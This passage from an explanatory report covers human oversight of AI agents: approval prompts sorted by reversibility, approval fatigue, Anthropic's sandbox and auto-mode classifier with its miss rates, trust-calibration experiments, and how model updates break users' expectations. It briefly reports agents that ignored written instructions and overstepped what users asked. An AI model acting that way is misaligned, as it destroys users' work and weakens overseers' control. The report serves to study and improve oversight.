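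| **Easy to undo** | The agent labels a message, then lists the change in its report. | Before it moves a meeting in a shared calendar, the agent announces the change and gives the user time to stop it. |
| **Hard to undo** | The agent names the files it wants to delete permanently and waits for approval. | The agent shows the final text and recipients of an email and waits for approval. |

The number of actions matters too. One wrongly archived message is easy to move back to the inbox, but moving back 5,000 may take a day. A sensible rule would therefore require the system to get approval above a certain number of actions, even if a single one is easy to undo.

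Developers can often avoid asking the user for approval by making the action reversible. An agent that moves files to a recycle bin for 30 days needs less supervision than one that erases them. A mail program can wait a minute before sending each message, though the delay helps only if the user is there to cancel the message.

The software around the model has to enforce these rules, because a written instruction alone may not stop the agent, as Jason Lemkin and Summer Yue found. After Lemkin's complaint, Replit's chief executive promised a mode that would let the agent plan and chat without changing the user's code.

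Actions can't always be sorted in advance, because a short command from an agent can start a program with many effects, some on other machines. When neither the software nor the user can tell what a command will do, developers can have the agent run it on a copy first and show the user what changed.

### Approval fatigue

Requests for approval protect only the users who read them. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. The company was concerned about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

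The figure doesn't show how many requests people approved without reading. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are bad, a perfectly careful user will approve 99%. To measure carelessness, researchers would need to find out how often people approve bad requests, for example by planting some in a test.

Fewer approval requests could make people safer. Suppose a user has time to read 200 requests a week and approves the rest unread. If the agent makes 1,000 requests in a week, 10 of them bad, the user will on average read only two of the bad ones. If the developer cuts the total to 160 without removing any bad ones, the user can read all 160, including the 10 bad ones.

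Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one such change, a sandbox that restricts the files and network connections Claude Code can reach. The agent can work inside those limits without asking each time. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. The company did not report whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

In 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model checks risky actions and blocks those that go beyond what the user asked for. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%. Auto mode is therefore safer than switching off all permission requests, but may be less safe than reading each one carefully.

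Users also change their own settings as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

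Some of them seem to have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in. That can be reasonable for a coding agent whose changes are easy to reverse. It works less well for an agent that clears an inbox while its owner is out, and the owner needs a stop button that works remotely. All these figures come from one company and mostly describe programmers, who may understand the requests better than other users.

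### When more information makes decisions worse

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment for the US Army Research Laboratory in which giving operators as much information as possible was not best. Sixty people guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching the vehicles' cameras for threats and answering questions from their commander.

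A software agent called RoboLeader advised them to change route at 18 points over three missions, and its advice was wrong at six of them. Participants could detect the wrong advice from their map and the commander's messages, which sometimes reported that a danger had passed. The researchers divided them into three groups of 20:

- One group received only the recommendation to change route.
- Another also received the reason, such as a possible bomb on the road.
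- The last group received the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

People who saw the reason alone accepted the fewest wrong recommendations. Those who also saw the age of the report accepted nearly as many as people who saw no reason. The reason also improved route choices overall, but there is only weak evidence that adding the age made them worse again.

It isn't clear why the extra detail hurt. Wright and colleagues think the age of the report made the situation ambiguous, so people deferred to the agent. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, a paper on the participants' eye movements, suggests the information probably overwhelmed them. But people in that group did not report a higher overall workload, so ambiguity seems more likely. The message gave the age of a report but not how much that age should lower confidence in it.

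The longest message in the experiment added one fact that was hard to use, and a clearer fact might have helped, so the experiment doesn't show that a medium amount of information is best in general. The right message also depends partly on what else the operator can see. In a second experiment, where participants could also see possible dangers on the alternative route, the agent's reasons had little effect on how often people accepted wrong advice, and differences between individuals mattered more.

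Sparrow and colleagues warn that extra information can clutter a display. *Efficiently Explained*, a paper on automated vehicles, points out that passengers have to process even an explanation they don't need, but that without one they may search the road for the reason behind an unfamiliar manoeuvre.

### Trying out the messages on users

Designers can't reliably tell in advance which messages will help, even when a message contains a fact that a careful operator would seem to want, such as the age of a report. Sparrow and colleagues recommend repeated testing to find out how much a system should reveal. The people in those tests should be as busy as real operators, because a message that works well for someone with nothing else to do may fail when they are also watching cameras.

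Testers can give different groups different versions of a message and include some cases in which the system is wrong. They should count how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice, because a message that makes people refuse everything would score well if testers counted only accepted bad advice. They should also measure how much the messages interfere with other work, as Rosenthal and Carter did with the Snake game.

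Asking people which version they prefer or trust most could lead testers to the wrong choice. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the group that performed best gave the agent the lowest ratings for trust and usability.

A test of an agent that asks for approval should last long enough for people to get bored. Testers could use a safe copy of the user's files and plant the same ten bad requests among 100 routine ones for one group and among 1,000 for another. If the second group approves more of the bad requests, the developer should reduce the number of routine requests before rewording them.

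## How can one tell whether testing has reduced surprise and misplaced distrust?

Planting bad requests in a test shows whether people catch one kind of mistake over a few hours. To find out whether characterisation has helped in everyday work, researchers need to know whether users predict the system better, rely on it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. No single measure covers all of this, and some can improve while users' decisions get worse.

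### What each measure misses

Trust questionnaires are cheap and can reveal doubts that people haven't acted on, but people's impressions can change even when the system doesn't. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments with simulated AI systems. Participants thought the system became less accurate over time when it detected objects in images and more accurate when it classified texts by topic, although its accuracy had not changed. Researchers who compare answers from the first and last week therefore need a second group of users who did not receive the test results.

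Reliance is what people do with the system's output, and software can log it. But the overall acceptance rate can mislead. If a system is right 80% of the time and users accept 80% of its answers, their trust may look calibrated even if they chose which answers to accept at random, taking about 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones out of every 100. Researchers therefore have to count accepted right answers and accepted wrong answers separately, which requires knowing which answers were right.

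Another measure, neglect tolerance, reflects how far people can leave a system unattended. Rosenthal and Carter estimated it from key presses in the Snake game, in 20-second windows around the moments when the robot might make a mistake. Players pressed keys more slowly when the robot erred. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that questionnaires are not sensitive enough to detect such changes, although their participants' trust ratings also fell clearly after errors. The game's main advantage is that it shows when attention shifts, but it doesn't show whether people were wise to leave the system alone. The operator in the Tempe crash, who was looking away from the road, would have scored well on this measure.

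The prediction tests that helped testers find surprising actions can also measure how good a user's mental model is, though people may not use the same knowledge at work. A user may also be able to predict an action without being able to judge it. For example, they may know that an agent will send an email without a preview but not know whether the text will be any good.

Users' reports of surprises can reveal situations that no tester thought of, but they undercount the surprises. The Dutch airline pilots had far more surprises than events serious enough to report. Users also can't report that the system failed to act if they didn't notice, and people who have given up on the system report nothing.

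Giving feedback can also change trust. In Honeycutt and colleagues' image experiment, people who corrected the system's work trusted it less and thought it was less accurate than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. This effect did not appear in the text experiments, perhaps because the corrections there were partly a matter of opinion. Developers who want users to send reports should keep the form short and also question a random sample of users, including those who never complain.

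### When more trust makes decisions worse

Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 80 are right. Users either accept each answer or reject it and do the work themselves. A user decides correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Evidence A might be a page describing where the system fails, and evidence B might be a single impressive average.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
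|---|---|---|---|
| **At first** | 50 | 10 | 50 + 10 = 60 |
| **After evidence A** | 72 | 4 | 72 + 16 = 88 |
| **After evidence B** | 78 | 18 | 78 + 2 = 80 |

Users accept 60 answers at first, 76 after A and 96 after B, so trust rises in both cases, but more after B. B also reduces misplaced distrust more than A does. Users reject 30 correct answers at first, 8 after A and 2 after B.

But B made users more willing to accept answers and worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. After seeing B, they accept 97.5% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 12.5 points before they saw any evidence, and it is 70 points after A.

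Whether B is still better than no evidence depends on the cost of an accepted error. If rejecting a right answer costs 1 unit and accepting a wrong one costs *c*, the total costs are

- at first: 30 + 10*c*
- after A: 8 + 4*c*
- after B: 2 + 18*c*

B is better than no evidence only if *c* is below 3.5, and better than A only if *c* is below about 0.43. For spelling suggestions, accepting an error may be only slightly worse than missing a correction, so B would help. B would do harm if accepting a wrong answer meant permanently deleting a file.

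An experiment in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used payoffs that fit this example. Participants gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for doing the work themselves. At those rates, the users in the table would earn 40 cents with no evidence, 224 after A and 24 after B. They would earn less after B than with no evidence, even though B produces 20 more correct decisions.

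### Recording trust step by step

Running estimates can show when trust changed, which totals like these can't. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) describe a chatbot testbed they built for hiring, financial and legal tasks, which keeps two such estimates on a scale from 0 to 1. *H* is the user's estimated trust, based mainly on whether they accept each answer and partly on their ratings. *M* is the system's estimated trustworthiness. A value of *H* − *M* well above zero indicates over-trust, and a value well below zero indicates under-trust.

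In one legal session, a fault lowered *M* from 0.73 to 0.49 while *H* stayed at 0.88. *H* fell to 0.65 at the next step, after the user had seen and rated the faulty answer. A session average would not show that *M* fell before *H*.

Fifteen people took part, producing 144 recorded steps. Their estimated trust did not change after 16 of the 25 faults. When the testbed detected over-trust and displayed only a standard warning to check the output, trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 occasions. A generic warning may therefore have little effect on trust, though the study is too small to settle this.

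The gap is only as reliable as *M*, which depended on a researcher's judgement of each fault and correction. *M* also started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark, while users' trust started at 0.66 on average. The testbed therefore classified all 15 people as under-trusting before they saw any answers. Testers could improve this by starting *M* at the system's measured success rate on the same kind of task. Ding and colleagues don't claim that their interventions caused the changes in trust, because the researcher also chose when to intervene.

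### A study of the whole chain

To test whether characterisation helps, researchers could give the same system to two groups of new users and vary only what they learn about it. One group would get ordinary instructions and the overall accuracy figure. The other would also get the characterisation results, in a one-page statement and in practice sessions. Both groups would train for the same amount of time. Researchers should randomly assign whole teams rather than individuals, since colleagues who sit together would share the statement.

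The study might run for eight weeks:

- Before they start and again at the end, users predict what the system will do, including in situations that the page doesn't mention.
- Software logs which actions users accept, check or override, and how long they leave the system alone.
- Reviewers who don't know which group a user belongs to judge whether a sample of the actions was right.
- Each week, a random sample of users reports any surprises, and the reviewers separate sound actions from errors.

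The last step matters because users who understand the system better may be surprised by fewer sound actions but more errors, so the total number of surprises might not change.

Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose a sound action surprises 40% of users with ordinary instructions during the eight weeks, but only 25% of those with the test results. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

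7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.15² = 149 people.

If the results lowered the share only to 32.5%, each group would need about 640 people. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals raises both numbers, because teammates tend to have similar experiences.

None of the studies closest to this design measures the full effect. Rosenthal and Carter varied what they told people about the same robot, but only over a few minutes, and the explanation did not come from test results. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested behaviour descriptions on separate items rather than over weeks of ordinary work. The Army laboratory measured soldiers' trust by questionnaire. CRiDiT tracked trust and reliance closely within one session but did not compare users with and without test results.

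### How an update can undo the gain

Any benefit such a study found might not last, because developers change their systems. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a program that predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so she now relies on it in the cases where it fails.

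In one experiment, people played an online game with an AI partner that labelled objects as defective or not. The partner was right 80% of the time and failed on a recognisable kind of object, such as blue squares. Players learned the pattern from feedback after each decision. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the partner's accuracy rose to 85%.

For some players, the update introduced no new errors, and their performance improved. The partner might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. For others, the partner began to fail on objects it had previously got right. These players did worse than those who kept the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

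Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

Suppose users know exactly which 80 of 100 answers to accept from the old version, which earns them 320 cents at the experiment's rates. The new version gets 85 right, but C is 0.95, so four of the 80 answers they rely on are now wrong. If they keep accepting the same 80, they earn 76 × 4 − 4 × 16 = 240 cents, a quarter less than before, even though accuracy has risen by five points.

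Ordinary training doesn't prevent this. When Bansal and colleagues simulated updates to models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, C ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Developers can penalise new errors during training, which at first improves compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further improvements reduce accuracy more. Where the loss becomes too great, Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* recommends helping users understand how the model has changed.

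Relearning was fairly easy in the game because the pattern was simple and feedback was immediate. People who delegate work to an AI agent may not discover an error for days, so they could rely on outdated expectations for much longer.

### The replacement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. GPT-5 arrived 451 days after GPT-4o, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), so users had had plenty of time to get used to the older model. Many protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

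In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest on X. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for practical purposes such as work. Some people had learned its quirks and built working routines around them. Much of that knowledge would have lost its value even if GPT-5 were better on average, as in Bansal and colleagues' game. Users also objected that OpenAI had given them no choice.

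*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared Reddit posts before and after model releases. After GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5. Complaints about inconsistent behaviour and forced upgrades increased. But the negative share fell by 10.5 points after Anthropic released Claude 4 together with general access to its coding agent.

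These posts are weak evidence about surprise. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post in public may differ from those who quietly adapt. Neither study measured whether users could predict what GPT-5 would do or how often it was right for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) set out to test users' claims about the models because its authors knew of no published study that had done so.

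### What to retest and what to tell users

After an update, testers should start with the cases the old version handled well, because users may have stopped checking those. They should then retest every statement on the operator's page, including the instructions for stopping the system. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends rerunning failure-handling tests after each code change. For an AI agent, a new model, tool, default permission or compaction rule can matter as much as new code.

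Testers should also look for changes in behaviour between versions that aren't errors, and repeat the prediction test with experienced users. Newcomers may find the new version predictable because they never learned what the old one did.

Release notes that mention only higher average accuracy would not have helped the doctor. Users need to know first what they can no longer rely on, then what the system does differently and finally what it does better. A notice for the invented email agent might read:

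- **Check this now:** Version 3.3 sometimes files scanned invoices in the wrong folder. Version 3.2 filed them correctly.
- **Different:** It archives newsletters without asking. You can turn this off in the settings.
- **Better:** It now works reliably in inboxes of up to 8,000 messages.

Users should get the notice before the update takes effect. Rahimzadeh and colleagues advise providers to keep established models available during a transition where possible, which gives people time to compare the versions on their own work. But a developer may have to withdraw the old version at once if it has a dangerous fault.

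Some problems will appear only in use. The guidebook therefore calls for testing to continue after the system is deployed, using logs, user feedback, realistic exercises and red teams (groups that deliberately try to make the system fail). This takes staff and money, and the logs can threaten privacy, especially when the system reads people's email.

Developers also need to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose users normally report three surprises per 1,000 tasks, or about six in a week with 2,000 tasks. If the reports are independent, chance alone would produce 12 or more in such a week only about 2% of the time. Receiving 12 in the week after an update therefore justifies an investigation, but the update may not be the cause. Users may have started giving the agent harder work, or the notice may have prompted them to report surprises they used to ignore.
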